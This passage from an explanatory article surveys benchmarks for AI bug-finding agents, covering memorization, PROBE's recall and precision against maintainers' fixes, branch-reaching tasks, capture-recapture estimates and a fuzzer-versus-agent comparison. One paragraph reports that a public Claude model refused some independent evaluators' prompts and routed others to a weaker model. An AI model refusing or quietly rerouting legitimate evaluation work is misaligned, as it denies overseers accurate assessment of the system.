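Some of the 21 bugs have been public for up to ten years, so the models' training data may include descriptions of them. Anthropic asked each of the nine models about all 21 bugs without giving it the source code. Antipov reports that the newer models have memorized some of the old bugs. The rise from one bug to 15 may therefore reflect more memorization as well as better searching.

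The informed results limit how much of Mythos 5's performance memory can explain. With code review and knowledge of the invariant, it found at least nine bugs that it had missed in all three blind runs. If it had remembered those bugs well enough to use that memory, it would already have known which rule to check. It may still have remembered some of the 11 bugs that it found blind.

Researchers could remove the bugs a model remembers and score it on the rest. Suppose a model could describe five bugs from memory and all five were among the 15 it found. It would have found 10 of the other 16, or 63%, with an interval of 39% to 82%. To compare several models fairly, researchers would have to use only the bugs that none of the models remembers, which could leave very few.

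Another solution is to use newer bugs. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, describes nine bugs from Anthropic's list of those that Mythos had found. Its author believes they all became public after the training cutoff of every model. He checked with Claude Opus 4.7, and partly by hand, that a model can identify each bug when pointed to the right place. Because Mythos found every bug in this set, the set can be used to measure how close other models come to Mythos, but not how many bugs Mythos misses. Recent bugs that people found without a model's help would avoid this problem, but they may become scarce as more developers search with AI.

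### Does a different output show understanding?

Pogorelec notes that the researchers assumed an agent that produces a successful input has reasoned correctly about the broken invariant. But an agent can also succeed by luck. For example, it might test `pack` on 300 a's only to measure its speed on long texts and still get credit for finding the lost letters.

An agent that is allowed to submit many inputs is more likely to expose a bug by luck. If one in every 1,000 plausible inputs exposes a bug, an agent that submits 1,000 independent inputs without suspecting the fault has a 63% chance of exposing it, and a 95% chance over three runs. If only one input in 100,000 exposes the bug, the agent's chance over three runs is 3%. Bugs that survived in widely used libraries are more likely to be of the rarer kind, but some of the 21 may have escaped notice because nobody checked the output.

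Researchers could measure the effect of luck by submitting 1,000 ordinary inputs for each bug, such as varied database commands or images, and counting how often the two versions differ. The poor results of fuzzing don't measure this, because a fuzzer normally reports only inputs that fail one of its checks. With the wrong checks, it would discard an input that happened to expose the bug.

It matters whether an agent triggered a bug by luck, because maintainers have no repaired version to compare against when looking for the one wrong output among 1,000. Researchers could require the agent to state which rule the bug breaks as well as submit an input. *Will It Mythos?* tests whether models can describe a bug accurately. But someone has to judge whether each description is correct, which Anthropic's comparison of outputs avoids.

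### Four libraries and one kind of program

The 21 bugs are a narrow sample because 17 come from SQLite and image-png. Bugs in the same library may be similarly hard for a model. If the results for two bugs in the same library had a correlation of only 0.1, the 21 bugs would give about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval for Mythos 5.2 would widen from 50–86% to about 44–89%. Even the wider interval applies only to programs like the four in this sample.

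All four libraries process data, and their rules are relatively easy to find. Decompressing a compressed file should return the original. The PNG format has a public standard, and SQLite's documentation describes the results of its commands. In a web application, the rules may depend on what a particular company wants, such as which employees may see which files.

Results on one such kind of bug suggest that the ranking of models may not carry over. The code-scanning company Semgrep tested models on flaws that let users reach other people's data by changing an identifier, such as an invoice number in a web address. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, Anthropic's Mythos ranked 15th out of 17 configurations for recall, although its precision was in the upper half. An older Claude model found 69% more flaws with the same precision.

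Semgrep could run Mythos only in Anthropic's security scaffold, and it says it used an internal language-model judge for Mythos. The scaffold or the grading may explain part of Mythos's low rank. Semgrep also has an interest in the result, because it sells tools that compete with AI models at finding such flaws.

### The developer tested its own models

Anthropic designed and ran the test, and it sells the models that score highest on it. A developer can unintentionally favour its own models, for example by adjusting the prompts until they suit those models. This is a greater concern for the absolute scores than for the gap between the blind and informed settings, because the gap compares each model with itself. Anthropic also published some unfavourable results, including that its best model missed six of the 21 bugs in the blind setting.

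Outside researchers could rebuild much of the test because the four libraries and their fixes are public, but testing the same models is harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with additional safeguards. The model refused some of their prompts, and others went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone repeating the 21-bug test would therefore need to record refusals and which model handled each request.

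## How many of the bugs that maintainers fix do agents find?

Anthropic's 21 logic bugs come from four libraries and provide little evidence about the everyday bugs that maintainers of most projects mainly fix. To measure how many of those an agent would find, researchers can give it an old version of a project and compare its reports with all the bugs the maintainers later fixed. The PROBE benchmark of October 2026 does this for 2,457 bugs in 20 projects.

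### SM-100, an earlier attempt

Butler and Gregory (2025), in *Agents reported thousands of bugs, how many were real?*, presented SM-100, a smaller benchmark of 100 fixed bugs that their start-up, Bismuth, had collected from more than 84 public repositories. They thought that searching a whole repository for one bug would take too long, so they divided each repository into subsystems and gave the agent only the files in the subsystems that the fix had changed. They did not describe the bug. But the known fix still determined which part of the code the agent saw (AI Engineer, *Agents reported thousands of bugs. How many were real?*).

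Bismuth's own agent found 10 of the 100 bugs, and the next best found seven. Bismuth is a vendor and ran the test itself, and the gap of three bugs could easily be luck. The low scores are more credible than the ranking, since Bismuth had no reason to make its own product look weak. Most agents missed a bug that left a web form counted as unsaved after the user had submitted it. Butler and Gregory thought a human developer would notice this immediately.

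They also checked the agents' reports by hand and found that 45% of the reports from OpenAI's Codex were valid, compared with 25% for Bismuth and 16% for Claude Code. Three other agents each filed about 900 to 1,300 reports, of which 3% to 10% were valid.

SM-100 has roughly one known bug per repository, so it can't measure what share of a project's fixed bugs an agent would have found before they were fixed. Measuring that share requires collecting all the bugs that the project's maintainers fixed.

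### From 13,254 commits to 2,457 bugs

Paina and colleagues froze 20 open-source projects as of 1 January 2025 and collected the bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten projects are in Python, six in TypeScript and four in JavaScript, and none has more than 200,000 lines of code. They include a SQL parser, a PDF viewer and a web framework. All three languages prevent memory faults like the one in `pack`, so the reference set contains no bugs of that kind.

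| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All commits in the 18 months | 13,254 |
| Commits that fix a bug | 4,296 |
| Separate bugs in those commits | 4,763 |
| Bugs whose code can be traced back to January 2025 | 3,345 |
| Bugs already present in January 2025 | 2,501 |
| Bugs left after merging duplicates | 2,457 |

A language model picked out the commits that corrected the program's behaviour, including large changes that contained only a small fix. It then split each commit into separate bugs, because one commit can fix several. Next, software traced the fixed lines back to the old files, and an agent searched the project's history to check that the bug already existed.

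Suppose that in March 2026 the maintainers of the text-compression library fixed the bug that made `pack` lose letters. That bug belongs in the set if it was already in the frozen version from January 2025. If they added a function in June 2025 and fixed a bug in it a month later, that bug doesn't belong, because no agent could find it in the frozen version.

The agent that checked the history could drop a bug only if it cited specific evidence, such as a commit showing that the faulty code came later. When in doubt, it had to keep the bug. This rule protects real bugs from deletion but lets some false ones through. Finally, a model described each remaining bug as if someone had just discovered it in the old code.

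### Errors in the reference set

To see how many false bugs remained, Paina and colleagues had another agent review the whole set. It rejected 209 bugs, or 8.5%, for reasons such as a fault that had arisen later or a description that contradicted the code. A human then judged a sample of 100 bugs without seeing the agent's verdicts and rejected 12.

The human and the agent disagreed about which bugs were false. The human rejected 12 of the same 100 bugs and the agent rejected 17, but only six were on both lists. They gave the same verdict on 83 bugs, but two reviewers who rejected 12 and 17 at random would agree on about 75. Deleting everything the agent rejected would have removed 11 bugs in the sample that the human accepted, so Paina and colleagues kept the whole set.

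The agent rejected bugs in this sample at twice its usual rate, so the sample probably contains more doubtful bugs than the full set. Corrected for this, the human's verdicts suggest that about 10% of the bugs in the reference set are not real. If agents never report these false bugs, a perfect agent would score 90%, and the best recall in the test, 20.8%, would correspond to finding about 23% of the real bugs. Errors of this size make little difference while recall is low, but they would matter a lot if scores approached 90%.

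The pipeline also dropped 1,418 real bugs because it could not trace their code back. This would bias recall only if those bugs were easier or harder to find than the rest.

### Matching reports with bugs

An agent in this test submits written reports, so the grader can't run an input the way CyberGym's grader does and has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same bug. For example, the agent might write that `pack` stores the length of a run in one byte, while the reference set lists wrong output for texts with long runs. The grader should match these two reports because they describe the same bug.

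Paina and colleagues compare every report with every reference bug from the same project in two steps. They first calculate six measures of similarity, such as whether the line numbers overlap, how close the descriptions are in meaning, and how many variable and function names the two share. If any measure exceeds its threshold, they ask a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, whether fixing one bug would also fix the other.

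They tested this method on 307 reports from three projects. Experts had confirmed 67 matches among the 17,177 possible pairs. The filter kept 2.7% of the pairs, including all 67 matches. Over five runs, 98.8% of the pairs that the model labeled as matches were correct, and it found 97.6% of the true matches. All the errors were on three pairs that people could reasonably disagree about.

The test was slightly easier than the real task. It paired agents' reports with each other rather than with reference bugs, and the researchers had partly tuned the filter on the same projects.

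A missed match lowers recall only if no other report matches the same bug. At the measured error rate, missed matches would lower the best agent's recall by about half a percentage point. A wrong match raises recall, and there are many more opportunities for one. The validation runs produced at most one wrong match in 17,177 pairs. The best agent filed 8,285 reports, which makes roughly a million pairs, so the same rate would produce up to 60 wrong matches. If each of them credited the agent with a bug it had missed, its true recall would be about 18% instead of 20.8%. The effect is probably smaller, because pairs that look alike cause the errors, and most of the million pairs have nothing in common.

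The matching rule is also lenient with broad reports. A report matches a reference bug if it describes a larger fault that includes that bug, and one report can match several bugs.

### Recall depends on how the search is divided

Agents that had to audit a whole repository in a single session found almost none of the reference bugs. Paina and colleagues then divided the projects' 4,468 source files into 740 groups and gave each group its own session, in which the agent could still open any other file. In the full version of this scaffold, the agent also received the group's source code, a description of the project, excerpts from related code and detailed instructions. The table shows how two models did with each set-up.

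| Set-up | Model | Reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session per repository | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86 | 0.6% | 17.4% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65 | 0.9% | 32.3% |
| 740 sessions, short instructions | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,656 | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,826 | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| 740 sessions, full scaffold | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% |

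Most of the improvement came from dividing the files. A single session probably fails because the agent stops after reading a small part of the code. When LogicStar (2026) ran Claude Code on its own software, the agent looked at 7% of the source files and reported 10 issues. LogicStar sells a bug finder and employs two of PROBE's four authors.

Precision, the share of reports that match the reference set, fell as the number of reports grew. This is partly because agents in the full scaffold are told to report every plausible bug, even speculative ones, on the assumption that somebody will filter them later. In a single session, the agents reported only a few bugs per project, and up to a third of these matched.

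With the full scaffold, no model exceeded 20.8% recall or 8.1% precision over the 20 projects. The table lists some of the results. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model and effort | Reports | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
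| Muse Spark 1.3, high | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | $164 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 4,204 | 11.0% | 6.9% | $655 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |

Agents that filed more reports tended to find more of the reference bugs (correlation 0.94). Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's effort from low to extra-high more than tripled both its reports and its recall but barely changed its precision, so the additional reports were about as likely to match a reference bug as the first ones. The number of reports doesn't explain everything, though, since Muse Spark 1.3 filed slightly more reports than GPT-5.6 Sol and found a quarter fewer reference bugs.

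Average recall across the configurations also varied by project, from 3% on sqlglot, the SQL parser, to over 40% on two small projects. Sqlglot contributes 512 of the 2,457 bugs, and without it the best recall would be 24% instead of 20.8%. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or other stronger models, so current agents may do better.

Some models' training data may have included the fixes. Seven of the ten models have a published training cutoff, and all seven dates fall within the 18 months. A model trained on the fixes should do better on bugs that maintainers fixed before its cutoff than on later ones. Paina and colleagues checked whether 27 runs did better on earlier or later fixes and found no convincing sign of a difference. This test is less informative for the three models without a published cutoff, because their training data may cover the whole period.

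### Are the unmatched reports wrong?

Paina and colleagues had a panel of language models judge 100 reports from each of nine models. Two judges examined each report, and two others took over if the first two disagreed. The researchers told the judges to write a program that demonstrated the fault. When the panel reached a verdict, it confirmed 96% of the reports that matched a reference bug and 84% of those that did not. Across both groups, the confirmed share ranged from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

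One of the researchers then judged 180 of these reports without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. The panel confirmed 147 of the same 180, including nine that the researcher rejected and 35 that the researcher was unsure about. The researcher and the panel agreed on 93% of the reports that both could decide, but this figure leaves out many difficult cases.

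The panel therefore probably accepts too many reports as real bugs. Of the reports on which the researcher reached a firm verdict, 75% were real bugs. Even if all 43 uncertain reports were false, 57% of the total would be real. The low precision on PROBE therefore mostly reflects real bugs that maintainers did not fix in those 18 months, and is a poor measure of how often agents are wrong.

### How high could precision go?

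Paina and colleagues estimate that a perfect agent's precision would be only 26% to 47%. This estimate depends on how many of the old bugs maintainers will fix after the 18 months, which the researchers predicted by modelling how quickly old bugs get fixed. They measured time in bug-fixing commits instead of days because the projects were busier in some months than in others.

Let F(x) be the share of all the bugs that maintainers will ever fix that they have fixed after x such commits. If they fixed k bugs during the N bug-fixing commits of the 18 months, the expected number after H commits is

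k × F(H) / F(N)

In the simplest version, every remaining bug has the same small chance of being fixed in each commit, so F(x) = 1 − e^(−βx). The data give β = 0.00112. For sqlglot, k is 512 and N is 979, so F(N) is 67%. At the same pace, the maintainers would make 3,263 bug-fixing commits in five years, which would raise F to 97%. They would then have fixed about 750 of the old bugs.

Paina and colleagues fitted this curve and two others, which allow the pace to slow as the easier bugs disappear. Across all the projects, the three curves predict 5,200 to 5,900 fixed bugs after five years and 7,200 to 9,400 after ten. Dividing the 2,457 bugs in the reference set by the highest and lowest of these totals gives the 26% and the 47%.

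To check the curves, the researchers fitted them to the first half of each project's fixes and predicted the second half. The predictions were 928, 957 and 1,008 bugs, and the actual number was 1,049. The curves therefore give reasonable but slightly low predictions over short periods.

The curves are useless over long periods. They predict that maintainers would eventually fix about 13,000, 15,000 and 748,000 bugs, the last of which is two bugs for every three lines of code. All the projects also share one β, which produces odd results. The simplest curve predicts about 750 eventual fixes for pint, a library for physical units, and about 770 for sqlglot, which has three times as much code and had 18 times as many old bugs fixed. This affects the five-year estimate less, because for a small project that estimate does little more than continue the current pace.

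The range of 26% to 47% applies to an agent that reports everything maintainers will fix within five or ten years and nothing else. An agent that also reported the real bugs nobody will ever fix would score lower. The range is not a strict ceiling, because a more selective agent can exceed it by reporting only a few bugs that are likely to be fixed soon. GPT-5.6 Luna reached 32.3% with its 65 reports.

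With the full scaffold, the agents stay far below the range. Their precision is about 7%, and at that level Paina and colleagues expect maintainers to fix 21% to 27% of the reported bugs within ten years. If 85% of the reports are valid, more than two thirds of the valid ones would still be unfixed after ten years.

### Agents and maintainers find different kinds of bugs

Paina and colleagues used language models to sort the reference bugs and the agents' reports into 33 types. Reports from different models closely resembled each other but differed from the maintainers' fixes. The table shows some of the largest differences.

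| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Special value not handled, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Supported kind of input not handled | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong public type declaration | 4.5% | 1.1% |

In the text-compression library, an agent would be more likely to report that `pack` miscounts long runs or fails on empty text. The maintainers would more often fix a reported bug in which `pack` handles ordinary letters but garbles accented ones, which it is documented to support. The first two faults are visible in a few lines of code. A reader can notice the third only by knowing what the code should contain and seeing that it is missing.

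Bugs that are hard to see by reading code also make up a larger share of maintainers' fixes than of agents' reports. Bugs that appear only on a particular platform or with a particular software version are 10.8% of the fixes and 4.7% of the reports. Bugs that a person has to notice on a screen or in a finished document, such as the unsaved form in SM-100, are 3.8% of the fixes and 0.7% of the reports.

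Some of these differences may come from the instructions, which were the same for every model. They told agents to spend their time reading code instead of building tests, and to look for faults such as empty inputs, off-by-one errors and inverted conditions, which agents report more often than maintainers fix. They also told agents to ignore code quality problems that don't affect how the program runs. An agent could easily take this to include wrong type declarations, which account for 111 of the reference bugs. Running the same models with different instructions would show how much of the pattern comes from the models.

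### Ten runs of one model

Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times at medium effort and Muse Spark 1.3 five times. Recall was stable across runs, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point for Luna. But on average, only 57% of the reports from one Luna run appeared in another.

Muse Spark found 15.9% of the reference bugs in a single run and 26.7% across five runs combined. If all the bugs had been equally hard to find, five runs would have found 58%, so the bugs must differ greatly in difficulty. The same bugs also tend to be easy for different models. Another model found a reference bug 87% of the time if all nine Luna runs had found it, but only 5% of the time if none of them had.

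Agents and maintainers differ even within a single type of bug. For each type, Paina and colleagues compared the share of one Luna run's findings that another run also found with the share of the reference set that it found. The first share was typically about six times the second. Luna's runs therefore tend to find the same bugs as each other, and these tend to differ from the ones maintainers fix.

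Reports that recur across runs are somewhat more likely to match. Keeping only the reports that appeared in all ten Luna runs raised precision from 7.0% to 10.5%, but this modest gain required ten times as many runs and discarded most of the reports.

The ten runs produced 7,472 distinct reports, 5,689 of which appeared in the first five runs. Two models that assume a limited number of possible reports fitted this pattern badly, but a model with a stable core of frequent reports and an endless supply of rare ones fitted well. That model predicts that the number of distinct reports will eventually grow by about 22% each time the number of runs doubles. A project has a finite number of bugs, so if this growth continued, almost all new reports would eventually be false, though ten runs are not enough to tell when.

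### A poor search or a poor yardstick?

These results might mean that agents miss the bugs that matter, since the best agent missed 79% of the reference bugs, each of which somebody considered worth fixing. Paina and colleagues argue that if maintainers had merely lacked time, they would have left the same types of bugs unfixed as they fixed. The agents' reports are of different types from the bugs maintainers fixed, which suggests that maintainers choose what to fix according to their priorities.

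That argument depends on the agents' reports being representative of the unfixed bugs. They may not be, because agents may notice mainly bugs that are visible in a few lines of code. The difference in types shows that agents and maintainers select different bugs, but not whose selection is less representative of all bugs.

The results might also mean that maintainers' fixes are a poor standard for judging agents. Maintainers can fix only the bugs they know about, and users are more likely to report a visible failure than a slightly wrong result. SQLite's developers apparently did not know about the bug in its change-logging code for 16 years. An agent that reported such a bug before the developers discovered it would have lost precision on a benchmark like PROBE. In addition, about a third of the reference bugs are unhandled kinds of input, missing table entries, unfinished features or wrong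 type declarations, and some people would call some of these missing features rather than bugs.

The second explanation accounts for much of the low precision, since most unmatched reports are real, but for less of the low recall. Even if we removed every bug in that debatable third and assumed the best agent had found none of them, it would have found only 31% of the rest. Agents in this set-up therefore miss most of the bugs that maintainers go on to fix.

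The first explanation also suits LogicStar's business. In June 2026, LogicStar advertised its product with a comparison headed "Claude Code Can Find Bugs. LogicStar Finds the Ones That Matter." Its tool found eight high-impact bugs in the company's own code, while Claude Code found none with its standard code-review instructions and four when it also received rules written by LogicStar. But LogicStar used its own software to judge which bugs were real and how serious they were. PROBE is better evidence, because outside maintainers decided what to fix and the published results don't include LogicStar's product.

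Researchers could test the two explanations by sending maintainers a random sample of the unmatched reports, each with a proposed fix, and counting how many they accept. If maintainers accepted most, PROBE's precision would greatly understate how useful the agents are. If they declined most, agents would mainly be finding real bugs that few people need fixed, as Keles suspected of some of the 500 he reported.

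## Does recall on known bugs carry over to unknown ones?

People who run an agent on their software mostly want it to find unknown bugs, but benchmarks measure recall on known ones. The scores help these users only if an agent finds both kinds about equally well, or at least if agents that find more known bugs also find more unknown ones.

### Known bugs are not a random sample

Recall against a list of known vulnerabilities is biased because the list contains only bugs that earlier tools and people were able to find. In SWE-Test, Shi and colleagues attribute this bias to the full list being unknown, but an incomplete list is not necessarily biased. If the known bugs were a random sample of a program's bugs, an agent's recall on them would on average equal its recall on all of them.

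This selection can be strong, as it is in CyberGym. Wang and colleagues took its cases from OSS-Fuzz and limited them to memory faults that a sanitizer can detect in C and C++ code. A fuzzer with enough time would score close to 100% on CyberGym, even if it found only a small share of all the bugs in those programs.

Agents also find bugs that fuzzers miss. Shi and colleagues report that in early 2026 an AI agent found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, an audio and video library. Fuzzers had run the faulty line more than five million times without detecting it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the types of vulnerabilities people discover. A reference set from 2020 would therefore probably contain a different mix of bugs from one collected today.

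Suppose a program has 50 crash bugs and 50 logic bugs. Past finders, mostly fuzzers, found 40 of the crash bugs and 10 of the logic bugs, and these 50 form the reference set. Agent A is good at finding logic bugs, and agent B is good at finding crash bugs.

| | Crash bugs found | Logic bugs found | Recall on the 50 known bugs | Recall on the 50 unknown bugs | Recall on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
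| Agent A | 30% | 70% | 38% | 62% | 50% |
| Agent B | 60% | 20% | 52% | 28% | 40% |

Agent B wins on the benchmark by 14 percentage points, but agent A finds more than twice as many of the unknown bugs.

A short formula gives the size of the error. Let aᵢ be the chance that the agent finds bug i, and rᵢ the chance that past finders found it and so put it in the reference set. In a large program, the expected difference is approximately

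recall on known bugs − recall on all bugs = Cov(a, r) / r̄

where r̄ is the mean of the rᵢ. The covariance, Cov(a, r), is positive if the agent tends to find the same bugs as past finders, and negative if it tends to find different ones. For agent A, the covariance is −0.06 and r̄ is 0.5, so the benchmark understates its recall by 12 points. It overstates agent B's recall by 12.

### Can a biased benchmark still rank agents?

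Many people only want to know which of two agents is better, and a biased reference set is often enough for that. If one agent is better at finding every kind of bug, it scores higher whatever mix of bugs the benchmark contains. The benchmark then ranks the agents correctly, even though their scores are wrong as estimates of recall on all bugs.

The order can be wrong when agents have different strengths, as A and B do. This is probably less of a problem when comparing language models with each other, because on PROBE the models' findings resembled each other more than they resembled the maintainers' fixes. It is more of a problem when comparing an agent with a fuzzer or a person.

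A fixed benchmark can also overstate progress. Suppose agent A's developer trains it on crash bugs, which a sanitizer can grade automatically, until it finds 70% of them. Its recall on the known bugs rises from 38% to 70%, but its recall on the unknown bugs rises only from 62% to 70%. Contamination can have a similar effect.

Researchers can reduce these problems by reporting recall separately for each kind of bug. In the example, readers would see that agent A finds 30% of crash bugs and 70% of logic bugs, and could choose the agent that suits their software. They would still not know how many unknown bugs of each kind their software contains. Known logic bugs may also be easier to find than unknown ones, so even separate figures could be too high for unknown bugs.

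### Asking for a branch instead of a bug

Shi and colleagues avoid the problem of an incomplete bug list by asking agents to reach branches in the code. A branch is a path a program can take after checking a condition. The agent has to write an input that makes the program take the target branch. A fuzzer has already found an input that does this, so the branch is known to be reachable. The fuzzer's input is hidden from the agent.

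In the text-compression library, the target might be the branch where `unpack` returns an error because the last count is missing. The agent would have to work out that a packed text ending in a letter takes this branch.

An agent gets two points for taking the branch and one for reaching the function that contains it. If it doesn't reach the function, it gets up to one point for following part of the right path. In the version with feedback, the agent can check the score of each attempt and try again.

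The test has 60 branches in 16 C and C++ programs. Shi and colleagues also ran an open search, in which agents spent 12 hours on each of 11 programs, trying to reach as much new code as possible while looking for bugs. The table gives the results for the five models tested in both. The first two columns of results come from runs with the Claude Code scaffold.

| Model | Branches taken with feedback | Branches taken without feedback | Coverage score in open search | Confirmed bugs in open search |
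|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max (preview version in open search) | 55.0% | 50.0% | 0.314 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 26.7% | 0.290 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 8.3% | 0.298 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 8.3% | 0.282 | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 15.0% | 0.250 | 0 |

The 55.0% was the best result of any configuration. Shi and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so stronger agents may do better. The scaffold also mattered a lot. GLM-5.2 took 41.7% of the branches with feedback in Claude Code but only 10.0% in the Terminus 2 scaffold.

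This design has advantages over a list of bugs. Every task is solvable, a program can grade it without judging whether two bugs are the same, and nobody has published the hidden inputs. It also shows where agents fail. Across the seven models that Shi and colleagues tested in Claude Code, agents with feedback reached the right function in 75.2% of attempts but took the target branch in only 48.4% of the attempts that reached it, so working out the exact condition was a bigger obstacle than reaching the function. Without feedback, the figures were 62.6% and 30.8%.

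However, a tool can run a line of code without finding the bug in it, as fuzzers repeatedly did with the faulty line in FFmpeg. The task also doesn't require the agent to decide where to look, and Shi and colleagues call it a proxy. It has a selection problem of its own, because every target is a branch that a fuzzer reached.

The open search does require agents to choose where to look. Each agent started with the inputs that a fuzzer had accumulated over 72 hours, so the easy code was already covered. The coverage score is the share of the remaining code that the agent reached:

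(final coverage − starting coverage) / (100% − starting coverage)

For example, an agent that raised coverage from 60% to 68% would score 0.2. But a given harness can't reach some of the code, and nobody knows exactly how much, so the highest possible score is unknown, like the total number of bugs.

The agents' 18 confirmed finds came to 13 different bugs in six programs. At least eight of the 13 were found by only one model, which suggests that more remain. Coverage did not reliably predict how many bugs a model found. On the Python interpreter CPython, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest coverage score, 0.33, but found no bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max scored 0.22 and found two.

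### Estimating the total from overlap

If researchers could estimate how many bugs a program contains, they could estimate an agent's recall on all of them. One method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains how biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If many animals in the second group carry tags, the population is probably small. According to *Context Engineering* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied this method to software inspections, in which several people check the same work for defects.

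Suppose a fuzzer finds 40 bugs in a library and an agent finds 30, of which 12 are the same. The agent has found 12 of the fuzzer's 40 bugs, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the bugs, its 30 bugs are 30% of the total, so the total is 100. In general, if two finders report n₁ and n₂ bugs with m in common, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The fuzzer and the agent have together found 58 different bugs out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 42 remain. The estimate is rough, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 65 to 129 for the total.

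The calculation assumes that the agent's recall is the same on all bugs as on the fuzzer's bugs, an assumption Shi and colleagues object to. If the agent and the fuzzer tend to find the same bugs, their overlap is larger than the calculation assumes, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the library has 200 bugs, 40 easy and 160 hard. The fuzzer finds 60% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones, and the agent finds 45% and 7.5%. On average, the fuzzer finds 24 + 16 = 40 bugs, the agent finds 18 + 12 = 30, and they have 10.8 + 1.2 = 12 in common. These are the same numbers as before, so the estimate is again 100, half the true total.

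Finders with different strengths cause the opposite error, an overestimate. In the earlier example, agent A and the past finders each found 50 bugs, with 19 in common, so the estimate is 132 bugs for a program that has 100.

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on current versions of 431 open-source projects. GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. From these counts, the formula gives a total of about 39 across all the projects. That is almost certainly far too low, since the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge found 25 unknown bugs in just ten projects. The estimate is probably low because the two models found the same easy bugs.

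Having more finders improves estimates of the total number of bugs. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four inspectors. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes estimators that allow for differences in how easy bugs are to find and how skilled the finders are. In its example, six samples of test reports contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear in only one sample each, and the estimated total is 24. But no estimator can reveal much about bugs that none of the finders could ever detect, because those bugs have no effect on the data.

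A correction for small numbers can hide a lack of evidence. The basic formula fails when two finders have no bugs in common, because it divides by zero. Chapman's version avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. *Context Engineering* applies it to a case where one reviewer found no defects and another found 12. The estimated total is 12, which would imply that no defects remain undiscovered, but a reviewer who found nothing provides no evidence of that.

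Researchers also need to know which bugs each finder reported. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the method requires the number of defects that each inspector alone found and the number that both found. Benchmarks that publish only each agent's total don't provide these counts.

### Estimating the total from planted bugs

Testers can also estimate the total number of bugs by planting some of their own. QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part I* credits Harlan Mills of IBM with proposing this method in 1972. Suppose testers plant 20 bugs in a library, and a search finds 10 of them along with 15 real ones. The search found half of the planted bugs, so if it also found half of the real ones, the library has 30 real bugs.

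The method can also show how confident testers can be that no real bugs remain. Suppose they plant nine bugs and search until they have found all nine, without finding any real ones. If the program had one real bug, and all ten were equally easy to find, there would be a 1 in 10 chance of finding the real one last. The testers can therefore be 90% confident that there are no real bugs. For 95% confidence, they would need to plant 19.

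The method assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find, which QATestLab identifies as its weak point. Suppose a program has 100 real bugs and testers plant 20 more. If a search finds 16 of the planted bugs (80%) but only 40 of the real ones (40%), the formula gives an estimate of 50 real bugs instead of 100. No controlled comparison has shown that agents find planted and real bugs equally well, so these estimates could be badly wrong.

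### A fuzzer and an AI system on the same code

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, shows how much a fuzzer and an AI agent differ in practice. Google uses both to check new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, is built for JavaScript engines. The AI agent, BigSleep, reviews each day's changes and writes inputs that trigger the bugs it finds. Groß counted both systems' reports in Chrome's bug tracker from April to September 2026.

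| What is counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities with at least one fix, without recognised duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

The lead changes twice between BigSleep and Fuzzilli, depending on what is counted. Many of BigSleep's early reports were about configuration problems with little effect on security, and many of Fuzzilli's did not lead to a separate fix. The two are close in the last count.

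In the bug tracker, the bugs the two systems reported had a 25% overlap. Groß thinks this method probably underestimates the overlap, so Project Zero also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. These estimated an overlap of about 60% between the bugs each system could in theory find.

The tracker may give a lower figure because of how the systems work. Fuzzilli usually starts testing new code within a few hours, while BigSleep runs once a day. If one system reports a bug and developers fix it before the other system tests the code, the tracker records only one finder. The tracker can also miss duplicates. In one case, Fuzzilli reported a crash that was probably a duplicate of another report, but the crash signatures differed slightly. The tracker closed the report when the crash disappeared later that day. Because the report had no fix of its own, it would not count in the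 last row of the table. If this happens when both systems find a bug, only one of them gets credit.

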